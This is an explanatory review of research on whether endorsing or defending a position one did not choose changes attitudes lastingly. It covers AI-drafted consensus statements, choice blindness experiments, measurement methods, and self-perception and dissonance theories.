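# Lasting attitude change after people endorse or defend positions they did not choose

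## Endorsing a position someone else wrote: the question and the terms

People who sign, vote for or argue for a position they did not arrive at themselves sometimes hold views closer to it afterwards. Psychologists have studied this change since at least the 1950s. They use "attitude" to mean how far a person is for or against something, and usually measure it with a rating scale. People "endorse" a position when they say, or show by voting for it or signing it, that they share it or at least find it acceptable. The research has a new practical use because AI systems now draft statements on behalf of groups, whose members then vote on the drafts.

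One such vote concluded an online conversation about freedom and equality among 2,409 Americans, at least five from each congressional district. The Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, hosted the conversation in September and October 2025. According to Power 107's *AI polling*, participants answered prompts in their own words and voted one another's answers up or down. AI models then condensed the material, with human oversight, into 27 short statements, one of which is that the law should treat everybody alike. The institute's founder, Scott Rasmussen, explained in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) that in the final vote a statement needed the approval of representatives from at least two-thirds of the districts. Most of the 27 had the agreement of more than 80 percent of participants, which Rasmussen took as confirmation of what the great majority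 of Americans believe. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, published by the institute's partner Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, reports that over 90 percent of participants felt the summary represented their opinions.

Ratification is the step at which participants approve or reject a statement drafted on their behalf. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders. Participants wrote answers and voted on each other's. An algorithm picked out the answers that had support on every side, and a GPT-4 model rewrote these as a small set of collective statements. Native speakers and representatives of each side reviewed the wording, and then every participant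 rated every statement on a five-point scale. This ratification vote was meant to guard against errors or bias that the AI or the human experts could have introduced. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90 percent agreement on every side, and five messages to residents of the region each won at least 84 percent.

Organisers in Taiwan reasoned in much the same way. About 400 people in 45 online rooms discussed how to deal with fakes on the internet. Language models combined their ideas, and more than 85 percent voted for the final bundle of proposals. In a talk archived on SayIt, one of the organisers described the vote as "creating a legitimate consensus" and said the organisers then took the figure to the three parties in parliament.

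### Approval as a check, approval as persuasion

All of these organisers treat approval as a check that a draft states people's views faithfully. This works only if people refuse drafts that misstate their views, so that a faithful draft gets many more approvals than a distorted one.

Another possibility is that approving a draft moves people's views towards it, which would make approval at least partly persuasion. Suppose a draft overstates how strongly a group favours a new tax. If approval works as a check, enough members object and the draft fails. If approval persuades, lukewarm members let the draft pass and then come to favour the tax more. A survey a month later would then show that the draft describes the group fairly well, even though it did not when they voted on it.

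Both things can be true of the same vote and the same person. Most people will accept a statement that is close to their view but doesn't match it exactly, and someone who would reject a gross distortion may still approve a mild one and drift towards it. A high approval rate therefore does not settle the question. Changes in view during the process don't settle it either, because people can also change their minds after hearing good arguments. Such changes were common among users of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

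The check and the persuasion both matter most when the draft commits people to something. After Rasmussen read out the American declaration, a woman in the audience pointed out that the agreement concerned "very general, feel-good kinds of claims" and wondered where the same people would stand on gun control or immigration. Konya and colleagues see the same problem in their own method. Bland statements are easier to agree on than specific ones, so a procedure that selects for agreement may drift towards blandness. Hardly anyone has a reason to refuse a platitude, so approval of one is weak evidence that the drafter understood the group. A platitude also leaves little room for persuasion, since nearly everyone agreed beforehand.

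Some researchers would rather avoid the situation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people wrote themselves from AI that writes the consensus statement, and warns that the second kind could replace deliberation. In practice the two can be hard to separate. The peacebuilders' model was instructed to keep the participants' own wording, but it still determined which ideas counted as distinct and how to phrase each one.

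### Four ways of coming to stand behind a position

There are several ways a person can come to endorse or defend a position they did not choose, and psychologists have studied some far more than others.

People can come to endorse a position they did not choose by being told, falsely, that they already hold it. In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly switch some of a participant's answers and then ask the participant to confirm or explain the switched version. A participant who doesn't correct the switch is then defending a view they believe is their own.

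People can also be assigned to argue for a position. In a classic 1954 study by Janis and King, participants argued for predictions about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. They knew that someone else had picked the position, but they came up with the arguments themselves. Psychologists call a position counterattitudinal when it opposes the attitude the person held beforehand.

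A person can also agree to a small request that implies a larger position. For example, someone who signs a short petition for a cleaner river is acting as an environmentalist would, even though they haven't claimed to be one. They may then be more willing to volunteer for a day if asked later.

The last way is ratification, in which the participant approves text that another person or a machine wrote. The participant knows where the text came from, can see all of it, is free to refuse it, and is not asked for reasons.

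Most of the evidence on lasting attitude change comes from studies of false feedback, assigned arguing and small requests. Much less of it concerns people knowingly approving a statement, so applying the findings to AI-drafted statements requires an inference that could fail at several points. A participant in a choice blindness experiment has a false belief about their own past, which the signer of a group statement does not. A participant who argues for an assigned position does mental work that a signer can skip. But a group statement draws on the signer's own comments, which may make it easier to adopt than a position unconnected to anything they said.

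### How researchers measure attitude change

The basic method is to ask people for the same rating more than once. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) is a good example. In the first experiment, people at Lund University in Sweden rated their agreement with 12 political statements on a line from 0 to 100. The researchers switched two of each participant's answers, then went over those two and two unswitched answers with the participant. A few minutes later, participants gave ratings again on paper, and they returned about a week later to give a third set.

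Measuring attitude change requires a comparison as well as two ratings, because ratings shift a little even without any treatment. People read the news, mark the line carelessly, or answer more extremely on one day than on the next. A comparison group, which gives the same ratings without the treatment, shows how much change would have happened anyway. Strandberg and colleagues used each participant's unswitched answers as the comparison. These moved by only about one point on the 100-point scale between the first and second ratings, so any much larger movement in the switched answers needs another explanation.

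The delayed follow-up matters because a rating taken within minutes can reflect something other than a changed attitude. Participants may remember what they just said, or may not want to contradict themselves in front of the experimenter. Waiting a week is a modest test of whether a change lasts, but a much better one than waiting ten minutes.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a common unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

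d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If one group averages 58 and the other 54, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.2. If the standard deviation were 10, the same four points would give a d of 0.4, because a gap of that size stands out more among people who mostly agree with each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants thought an issue through with an AI chatbot before a small-group discussion. Their discussions were of higher quality than those without any such reflection, with a d of 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score in the better group is above about 62 percent of the scores in the other, which is a real difference but would be hard to spot by watching a few of the discussions.

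### The reading effect and the signing effect

Anyone who approves a draft has normally read it first, and reading alone can change minds. To separate the effect of signing from the effect of reading, an experimenter needs three randomly assigned groups: one that never sees the text, one that only reads it, and one that reads it and is then asked to sign. Some time later, everyone rates their attitude.

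The reading effect is the average later attitude of people who only read the text, minus that of people who never saw it. The signing effect is the average later attitude of people who read the text and were asked to sign it, minus that of people who only read it. Suppose attitudes are measured from 0 to 100, with higher scores closer to the text's position, and the later averages are 50 for people who never saw the text, 54 for those who only read it and 57 for those asked to sign it. The reading effect is four points and the signing effect is three. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would find a seven-point difference and might wrongly attribute all of it to signing.

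The signing effect has to be measured across everyone who was asked to sign, including those who refused, because people who agree to sign already differ from those who refuse. Suppose 100 people only read a draft. Of these, 60 like it and rate it 70, while 40 dislike it and rate it 30, so the average is 54. Another 100 people with exactly the same views are asked to sign the draft. The 60 who like it sign, the 40 who dislike it refuse, and nobody's attitude changes. The signers average 70, so comparing only them with the people who just read the draft would wrongly show a 16-point effect. The average over everyone asked to sign is 54, which correctly gives a signing effect of zero.

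Experiments with false feedback suggest that this problem is serious in practice. In the study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' confidence in their original answers averaged 56 out of 100 where they let the switched answer stand, and 70 where they changed it back. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study of 118 people, participants with more extreme original attitudes were more likely to correct the switched answers. People who accept a position they did not choose may well be those who held their views least firmly to begin with, and such views can shift for many reasons. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn political scientists against the general mistake of sorting participants by something they did after the treatment began, which undoes the similarity between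 groups that random assignment creates.

Medical researchers call this rule "intention-to-treat". They analyse patients in the group they were assigned to, even if some never took the treatment. *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?* explains why with a simple example. If everyone who failed to lose weight dropped out of a diet study and was excluded from the analysis, all diets would look equally effective. The same article notes that analysing everyone assigned to a treatment does not show what the treatment does for those who actually follow it. According to *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions*, the analysis estimates the effect of the offer rather than of taking part.

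For signatures, the offer is the request to sign. Suppose 60 of 100 people sign and each moves five points towards the draft, while those who refuse don't move. The signing effect, averaged over all 100, is three points. It could be smaller if refusing hardens people against the text. A small signing effect therefore does not rule out a larger change among the signers. It is still the effect an organiser needs to know, because an organiser can decide whether to ask for signatures but not who signs.

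### Four positions on what happens

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would, so someone who has endorsed a statement may conclude that they must agree with it. In cognitive dissonance theory, inconsistent thoughts such as "I signed this" and "I don't believe it" cause discomfort, which a person may relieve by changing the attitude. On the self-persuasion view, people change their minds because of the arguments they generate for a position, so a signature given without any thought should have little effect. Sceptics think the change is smaller than it looks, or fades, or is something else, such as a difference that existed before anyone signed.

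## The self-perception view and the choice blindness experiments

Daryl Bem, an American social psychologist, proposed self-perception theory in 1967 and stated it most fully in 1972. He argued that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour to the extent that inner cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret, which puts them in much the same position as an outside observer. In one of his examples, a man who wonders whether he likes brown bread concludes that he must, because he is always eating it, and his wife would give the same answer for the same reason.

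Observers also take circumstances into account. They learn little about a man's tastes from watching him eat brown bread on doctor's orders, and Bem thought that people discount their own behaviour in the same way. People should therefore treat their own signature as evidence of their attitude only if they gave it freely. It should count for less if they already have a clear view on the subject, since they can consult that view directly. On this account, signers' attitudes can change even if they feel no discomfort and think up no arguments.

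The theory also implies that someone who infers an attitude from recent behaviour may not notice that the attitude is new. Bem tested this with Keith McConnell in 1970. Students reported how much control they thought students should have over the courses their university offered, and about a week later they wrote an essay against such control. Some then gave their current attitude, while others tried to recall their answer from the week before. Among students who had written the essay by choice, current attitudes moved towards the essay's position, and those asked to recall their earlier answer remembered it as about the same as these new attitudes. People often use their present view as a guide to their past one, so attitude change from any cause could produce the same errors, and they don't show what caused the change here.

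Writing an essay also involves thinking up arguments, so these students could have been influenced by their arguments as well as by the fact that they had written the essay. In experiments published in 2000, Dolores Albarracín and Robert Wyer told students that they had unknowingly supported or opposed the introduction of comprehensive exams. The students had done neither, but their attitudes and later votes still tended to follow the false feedback. Because they were told the behaviour was unconscious, they had no memory to contradict the feedback. People who have just filled in a questionnaire do have such a memory, so it is less obvious that false feedback would work on them.

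### Switching a choice and asking for the reason

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University published the first choice blindness experiment in 2005. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, traces the idea to work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s. Nisbett and Wilson laid out identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked people to choose one. People tended to choose from the right-hand end and then gave reasons such as the quality or the type of knit. Those reasons had to be wrong, but the evidence was a pattern across the whole group, which couldn't show that any particular person had chosen by position. The Lund researchers wanted a method that could detect an individual's mistaken explanation as it was given.

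The choice blindness experiments use a trick from card magic. The participant looks at photographs of two women's faces and points to the more attractive one. The experimenter has hidden a second card behind each photograph, with the other face on it. The experimenter lowers the photographs and slides a card across the table, and the participant picks it up and explains the choice. In some rounds this is the hidden card, so the participant explains the choice while looking at the face they turned down.

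Participants reported the switch only 13 percent of the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Otherwise they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing features that only this face had. Some may have noticed more than they mentioned. But before revealing the trick, the researchers asked them whether they would notice if someone swapped their chosen picture for the other one, and almost everyone said yes.

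In ordinary life, a person's choice matches the record of it, so nobody can tell which one they rely on when explaining the choice. Choice blindness experiments use a trick to make the two differ. In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) set out two ways of understanding participants who go along with the false record. Participants may be mistaken about what their choice is, or they may have changed their choice by the time they give their reasons. A later retest is relevant because the original preference might well return if participants were only mistaken.

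### Moral and political answers

Faces are an easy case for this method, since few people have a settled view about a stranger in a photograph. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried it on moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic.

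The researchers printed the statements they meant to reverse on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of the survey. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue, exposing a version of the statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email now saw their mark next to the claim that governments should be allowed to. Participants read three of their answers aloud, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter restated each position in plain words to rule out a misreading, then discussed the reasons for it.

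Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only when the researchers questioned them at the end. Sixty-nine percent of participants left at least one uncorrected. Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers then judged transcripts of the explanations, and they agreed unanimously that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants noticed reversals of extreme opinions more often, but they still missed nearly a third of them even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching the reversals than anyone else. Because Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the session, they could not measure whether any change lasted.

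The next study also measured what happened after people accepted the false answers. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) interviewed 160 people during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-point line from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 of the participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. These participants each explained about four of the altered answers, and they corrected 22 percent of those. The experimenter and each participant then added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. For 92 percent, the total favoured the side they had not supported,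 and they accepted it as their own.

Voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points in a control group whose answers the researchers left alone. Hall and colleagues also reported that 48 percent of participants were open to changing sides, but this figure includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. About 35 percent changed category: 10 percent switched coalitions, 19 percent became undecided, and 6 percent began undecided and then picked a side.

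These are large shifts, but the participants gave their final voting intention moments after an experimenter had added up the score in front of them, and some may have adjusted their answer to avoid looking inconsistent. About half of those who didn't shift said they were ignoring the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before. This fits Bem's theory fairly well, since a voting history is also a record of behaviour, and a longer one than a single survey.

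In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat the result before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off and could not. Trained magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants failed to notice 60 percent of the switched answers they had to justify, but none of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5 percent of the treatment group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

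The two countries' results are somewhat closer than they look. The Argentine study recorded which candidate people would vote for, so it would have missed the small shifts along a scale that made up much of the Swedish effect. Still, 10 percent of the Swedish participants switched sides completely, and nobody in the Buenos Aires interviews did. Rieznik and colleagues report that participants there often mentioned strong feelings against the other party, or said that the 12 questions did not cover what they really cared about. So people can accept false answers on particular issues without drawing the broader conclusion about themselves that those answers imply.

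### A retest after one week

None of these studies measured lasting change. Strandberg and colleagues measured it in 2018 by waiting longer to reveal the trick. Their two experiments had final samples of 140 and 232 people, mostly in their early twenties. The statements were policy proposals that Swedes were debating at the time, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state.

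Participants marked their answers on a tablet, which moved some of the marks across the midpoint. Each false mark landed at a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85, so someone who had marked 80 might see 25. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an acknowledge condition or an explain condition. In the acknowledge condition, participants read the statement aloud, said where their mark was, and said whether this meant they agreed. In the explain condition, they also gave their reasons. The experimenter asked why they held the view but did not argue or add anything. Participants could change any answer with a button on the screen, which the experimenter pointed out to those who hesitated.

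The researchers flipped the scale for answers that began below 50, so that every original answer was above 50. A fall from 75 to 40 then meant that the person had moved 35 points towards the false answer, whichever way they had originally leaned.

Participants accepted 52 percent of the switches in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. When they rated the same statements again, many of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. The table gives the percentage of answers on the opposite side. The column for all switched answers combines the accepted and corrected ones in proportion to how often each occurred.

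| Retest | Accepted | Corrected | All switched | Unswitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 43% | 11% |
| Experiment 1, one week later | 41% | 10% | 26% | 12% |
| Experiment 2, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 36% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, one week later | 47% | 8% | 27% | 17% |

People could read the news and talk to friends during the week, and nobody reinforced the false answer. Even so, more than 40 percent of the accepted answers were still across the midpoint at the end of it, though the effect had clearly weakened.

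Strandberg and colleagues then combined both experiments in one statistical model. It starts from the answers that participants corrected after merely acknowledging them, which had moved 3.0 points towards the false answer within minutes. Accepted answers moved another 16.6 points, for a total of 19.6. When participants also explained the accepted answer, it moved a further 10.7 points, which brings the total to 30.3. Over the following week, accepted answers drifted back by 9 or 10 points in both conditions. The same model gives these average movements for each group:

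| Answer | Minutes later | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |
| Accepted and only acknowledged | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Corrected after explaining | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Corrected after acknowledging | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

On these figures, acknowledging a false answer shifts people's attitudes by about 10 points a week later, and explaining it shifts them by about 20. The researchers compare this with a study in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation, meant to help people see another's perspective, changed attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100. By that standard, spending a few seconds acknowledging a false answer would have a remarkably strong effect.

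### Who accepts the false answers?

Comparing accepted with corrected answers has the same weakness as comparing signers with refusers. Although the researchers chose at random which answers to switch, whether a switch was accepted depended on the participant. In the second experiment, as in the first, participants were more likely to accept a switch when they held the original view weakly. Their confidence in the original answer averaged 58 out of 100 where they accepted the switch and 77 where they corrected it.

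Comparing only the accepted switched answers with unswitched ones doesn't solve this problem. Unswitched answers include firm views as well as weak ones, so on average they should be steadier than the accepted answers, from which participants have removed many of the firm views. The ideal comparison would be with unswitched answers that participants would have accepted if the tablet had switched them, but no one can identify those.

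A fair comparison uses all the switched answers, including the ones that participants changed back. Chance determined which answers were switched, so the switched and unswitched answers should contain the same mixture of firm and weak views. The difference in how far the two sets moved therefore estimates the average effect of switching an answer. In the first experiment, switched answers had moved 12.8 points further than unswitched ones at the first retest, but this difference fell to 4.6 points by the end of the week. In the second experiment, it fell from 12.1 points to 7.3.

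These figures are much smaller than those for accepted answers, but they rest on random assignment. The 5 to 7 points are also the fairer comparison with the doorstep conversation, because the average effect of a persuasion method normally includes the people it failed to persuade. There is little risk that dropout biased the results, because each participant gave both switched and unswitched answers, so anyone who missed the second session removed some of each.

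In both experiments, accepted answers had moved 13 or 14 points further than corrected ones after a week. Participants accepted about half the switches and hardly moved on the rest, and the average change across all switched answers was, as expected, roughly half as large. Most of the change therefore probably happened among the people who accepted the false answer, though this doesn't prove that accepting it changed them.

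### Did explaining make a difference?

The same problem affects the finding that explaining roughly doubles the change. Across all switched answers, the explain condition made no significant difference in either experiment. At the first retest, switched answers had moved further in the explain condition, by 3.0 points in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second. The standard errors, which measure how much an estimate typically varies by chance, were 3.1 and 3.7, so explaining may have added several points or nothing.

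The two analyses differ partly because people who had to explain an answer corrected it somewhat more often. In the first experiment, correction rates were 53 percent in the explain condition and 44 percent in the acknowledge condition; in the second, they were 56 percent and 46 percent. These differences were not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other predictors, such as confidence. But even a modest difference in correction rates changes which people remain in the group that accepted the answer.

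A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Across both experiments, people accepted about 55 of every 100 switches when they only acknowledged them, and about 45 when they also had to explain. Suppose the extra ten acceptances come from people with fairly firm views, who correct the switch when asked for reasons and whose attitudes don't move when they let it stand. Suppose also that the other 45 answers move 20 points in either condition, so that explaining has no effect on them. The average shift among accepted answers would then be 20 points in the explain condition and about 16 points (900 divided by 55) in the acknowledge condition. Explaining would appear to add nearly four points, though it had only prompted more corrections.

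The actual gap after a week was about ten points, so this kind of selection probably does not account for all of it. The case that explaining adds something is therefore fairly good, but weaker than the comparison of 10 and 20 points suggests. The model's range for the extra movement among accepted answers at the first retest is 3.4 to 16.1 points, and selection could explain all of that movement if the true figure is near the lower end.

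In the second experiment, the researchers also timed participants' explanations of their answers, which lasted between 36 and 255 seconds and averaged 93. Longer explanations of accepted answers did not go with larger attitude changes, which suggests that talking at length was not what fixed the new attitude in place. Longer explanations did go with larger changes among the answers that participants eventually corrected. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began to defend the false answer before they realised that something was wrong and backed out. However, time is a crude measure, since it includes pauses and, for corrected answers, the time spent entering a new one.

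### How well does self-perception explain the results?

Strandberg and colleagues favour an explanation close to Bem's, in which people who accept a false answer come to believe that they gave it and infer that they hold the attitude it expresses. When they rate the statement again, they have two pieces of evidence about their view: a trace of their original answer and the answer the tablet showed them. If they give the two equal weight, the new rating should fall about halfway between them, as it roughly did at the first retest. The researchers don't think this is irrational, because people who trust themselves to fill in a simple form have good reason to believe the answers on it.

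The evidence for Bem's condition about weak inner cues is mixed. People accepted false answers more often when they were less confident or held less extreme views. But general interest in politics, which one might expect to bring clearer views, made no difference to whether they corrected a switch. A better predictor was how well they did on a short reasoning test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People who resisted those answers were also better at correcting switches. This could be because they knew their own views better, but it could equally be because they remembered their earlier answers better.

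Weak cues seem to matter less for how much attitudes change. In the first experiment, initial confidence did little to predict the size of the later change. If people who are unsure of their views rely more on the record of what they said, their attitudes should have changed more. Perhaps confidence mainly determines whether people notice the switch, and anyone who misses it treats the record as good evidence.

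In an article for Scientific American, the researchers gave a somewhat different explanation. People usually become defensive when someone else criticises their opinion. False feedback gives them nobody to argue with, so they are free to consider the merits of a view they would normally dismiss. On this account, that matters more than the feedback's role as evidence of their own attitudes. The 2018 experiments can't separate these explanations, because participants who accepted an answer both believed it was theirs and had a chance to see merit in it.

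Participants may instead have simply remembered the false mark and put their new one near it. Their answers drifted back towards the originals over the week, as would be expected if that memory was fading. Researchers could learn more by asking related questions whose answers they hadn't switched. If people have drawn a real conclusion about what they think, it might show up in those answers too.

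### Moving American voters towards the middle

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) report two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced", by marking a line with one candidate at each end. Where a mark showed a strong preference, the researchers moved it towards the middle, so that the participant appeared more open-minded than they were. Earlier studies had moved people's answers to the opposite side.

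For the first experiment, they approached people at the first televised debate and in New York parks, and analysed results from 122 of them. The experimenter switched the paper survey by sleight of hand for 69 of these people and left the others' answers alone. The 69 had given an average of 4.3 neutral answers out of 12, but after the switch and any corrections they appeared to have given 7.9. They corrected only 12 percent of the switched answers that the experimenter asked them to explain. When the experimenter told them that most of their answers were open-minded and asked why, 94 percent offered a justification. One participant who had heavily favoured Trump said that he didn't really stand for either candidate.

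The New York sample leaned strongly towards Clinton, so the researchers ran a second experiment online with 498 people shortly before the election. They moved five answers for each of the 405 people in the experimental group. Participants corrected 41 percent of the moved answers, far more than in New York. Clinton and Trump supporters behaved almost identically, correcting an average of 2.3 and 2.4 of the five moved answers, and a little over 70 percent of each group justified the open-minded score.

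Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the higher correction rate online. One follows from self-perception theory. People don't expect a paper form to change after they have filled it in, so they must take the marks on it as either their own opinion or a string of large mistakes. Websites often malfunction, so a participant who sees an odd answer on a screen can blame the software. People may trust a record of their behaviour only as much as they trust the medium that keeps it. The online participants also did not have to explain individual answers aloud and were told to take a second look, so the two experiments can't isolate this reason from the others.

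Neither experiment included a follow-up session, so they provide no evidence of lasting depolarisation. Even within the same session, the new moderation did not spread to broader judgements of the candidates. Many people with switched answers had just explained why they were open-minded about the election, but they still favoured their own candidate as much as the control group did. When participants in New York rated how competent each candidate was as a leader, the gap between the candidates was 53 points among people with switched answers and 48 points in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Online, the two groups also gave similar answers when they compared the candidates overall.

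This may be because people judge a candidate's competence separately from traits like charisma, or because most Americans had heard a great deal about both candidates by the autumn of 2016. But the result shows that an articulate defence of a position is poor evidence that the speaker's wider views have changed.

### Later studies

McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, applied the method to religious beliefs in three studies, asking, for example, whether there is life after death and whether religion does good in the world. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had originally said. Their later ratings moved toward the reversed answers, with a Cohen's d of more than 1, which is a large effect for a subject on which people are supposed to have deep convictions. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect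 the switches.

Most studies of political and religious attitudes involve members of one group at Lund, so results from elsewhere are especially useful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare two AI-written answers and pick the better one, a task AI companies often pay people to do. In a fifth of the rounds, Wu then presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these switches, which is close to the result for faces and well above the roughly 50 percent that participants let stand in the 2018 political experiments. The higher rate fits Bem's theory, because hardly anyone has a prior opinion about two unfamiliar paragraphs. It could also reflect the design, since participants never saw the two answers side by side again. Wu did not measure participants' attitudes afterwards.

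*Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, by Olson, Artenie and colleagues, is the closest later test of lasting change. The researchers, one of whom had worked on the American voter study, registered their plans in advance and recruited 145 students. The students filled in questionnaires about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they could be useful, and then explained their answers to three items. For one group, the researchers had secretly altered these answers to indicate less avoidance, and 80 percent of that group did not notice. A week later, these students reported less avoidance on the altered items than students who had explained their own answers. So did a group who had knowingly explained made-up answers, which suggests that the change may not require a false belief about one's past.

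This supports, in a different country and on a different subject, the 2018 finding that a change can last a week. The change was also narrow, as in the American results. The students' answers to other items on the same scale did not shift, nor did their life satisfaction or level of depression.

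## The dissonance view: people change to remove a conflict

In the experiment by Olson and colleagues, attitudes shifted even among students who knew they were explaining made-up answers. Cognitive dissonance theory is about people in a similar position, who know what they think but have just said something else.

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, published dissonance theory in 1957. He argued that two thoughts are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other, and that people find this unpleasant enough to want to remove the conflict. Someone who has signed a statement they disagree with can't take the signature back, so changing their opinion may be the easiest way to remove the conflict. They can instead decide that the issue doesn't matter much, or that the organiser left them no real choice. Psychologists have measured attitude change more than these other responses.

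Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat the amount of dissonance as depending on a simple ratio:

D / (D + C)

D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person said. C is the total weight of the thoughts that fit with it, such as the knowledge that someone offered a reward. Suppose D is 4. The ratio D / (D + C) is 0.8 for a person who had only a weak reason to speak, with a weight of 1, and 0.25 for a person who had an excellent reason, with a weight of 12. Nobody can measure thoughts in these units, but the ratio implies that people should change their minds most when the pressure on them was only just enough to make them comply, and that a bigger reward should produce less change.

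Psychologists test this prediction with induced compliance, in which they lead people to argue or act against their own attitude. Herbert Kelman had already found in 1953 that a large reward changed opinions less than a smaller one. But more people complied for the large reward, so the groups who complied were no longer comparable.

### One dollar or twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford University spend an hour on two tedious tasks. The students loaded spools onto a tray and emptied it again for half an hour, then turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told them that participants in another group first heard from a hired student that the tasks were fun. The experimenter then claimed that the hired student had not turned up, and offered some participants either one dollar or twenty dollars to stand in. They had to tell the next participant,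 a young woman who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks had been interesting and enjoyable. A control group did not receive this offer.

An interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students believed the interview was part of a separate review of the department's experiments. The control group's average rating was −0.45. Students who received one dollar averaged +1.35, while those who received twenty dollars averaged −0.05, hardly different from the control group. All three groups gave similar answers about how much they had learned, so the small payment doesn't seem to have made students more positive about everything.

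Each average comes from only 20 people, and the researchers discarded the results of another 11, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some of these had become suspicious or refused the money, and two had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. If all 11 had given the control group's average rating, including them would have reduced the gap between the two paid groups from 1.4 points to 1.0. The exclusions may have inflated the result, but they probably don't account for all of it.

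Self-perception theory predicts the same pattern without assuming any discomfort, because people should discount their own praise more if they were paid twenty dollars for it than if they were paid one.

### From payment to free choice

Payment is an awkward way to vary how much justification people have, because a large sum can also please them or make them suspicious. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones varied people's freedom to refuse as well as their pay. Students wrote essays supporting a law that banned certain speakers, such as communists, from state campuses. The smaller payment led to more favourable attitudes towards the law when the experimenter stressed that the decision to write was theirs, but the larger payment did so when the experimenter assigned the essay, as an ordinary reward might.

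Later researchers mostly dropped the payments and compared people who had a free choice with people who followed an instruction. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes how researchers came to see free choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change. People whom an experimenter told to write the essay can explain their behavior by the instruction and have little conflict to resolve, but people who could have refused don't have that excuse.

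An organiser who wants a meaningful ratification vote makes sure people are free to say no. According to the standard version of dissonance theory, that freedom also makes signing more likely to change the signer's attitude.

### Separating dissonance from self-perception

Varying choice did not settle the argument with Bem, because he also expected people to learn more about themselves from what they did freely. The two theories differ over whether discomfort plays any part in attitude change. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974) by giving people something else to blame for their discomfort.

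Researchers gave 77 male first-year students a placebo pill, supposedly for an unrelated experiment. They told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own views, either by choice or on instruction. Among those who expected no side effects, students with a choice moved further towards the essay's position than students without one. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense and grew among those who expected it to relax them.

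Zanna and Cooper concluded that students who could blame the pill for their tension had no need to change their attitudes, while students who felt tense despite being told the pill would relax them took the conflict especially seriously. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel note that students who expected to feel tense did report more tension. Self-perception theory can't easily explain these results, since what students were told about a pill should not change what they infer about their attitudes from having written an essay.

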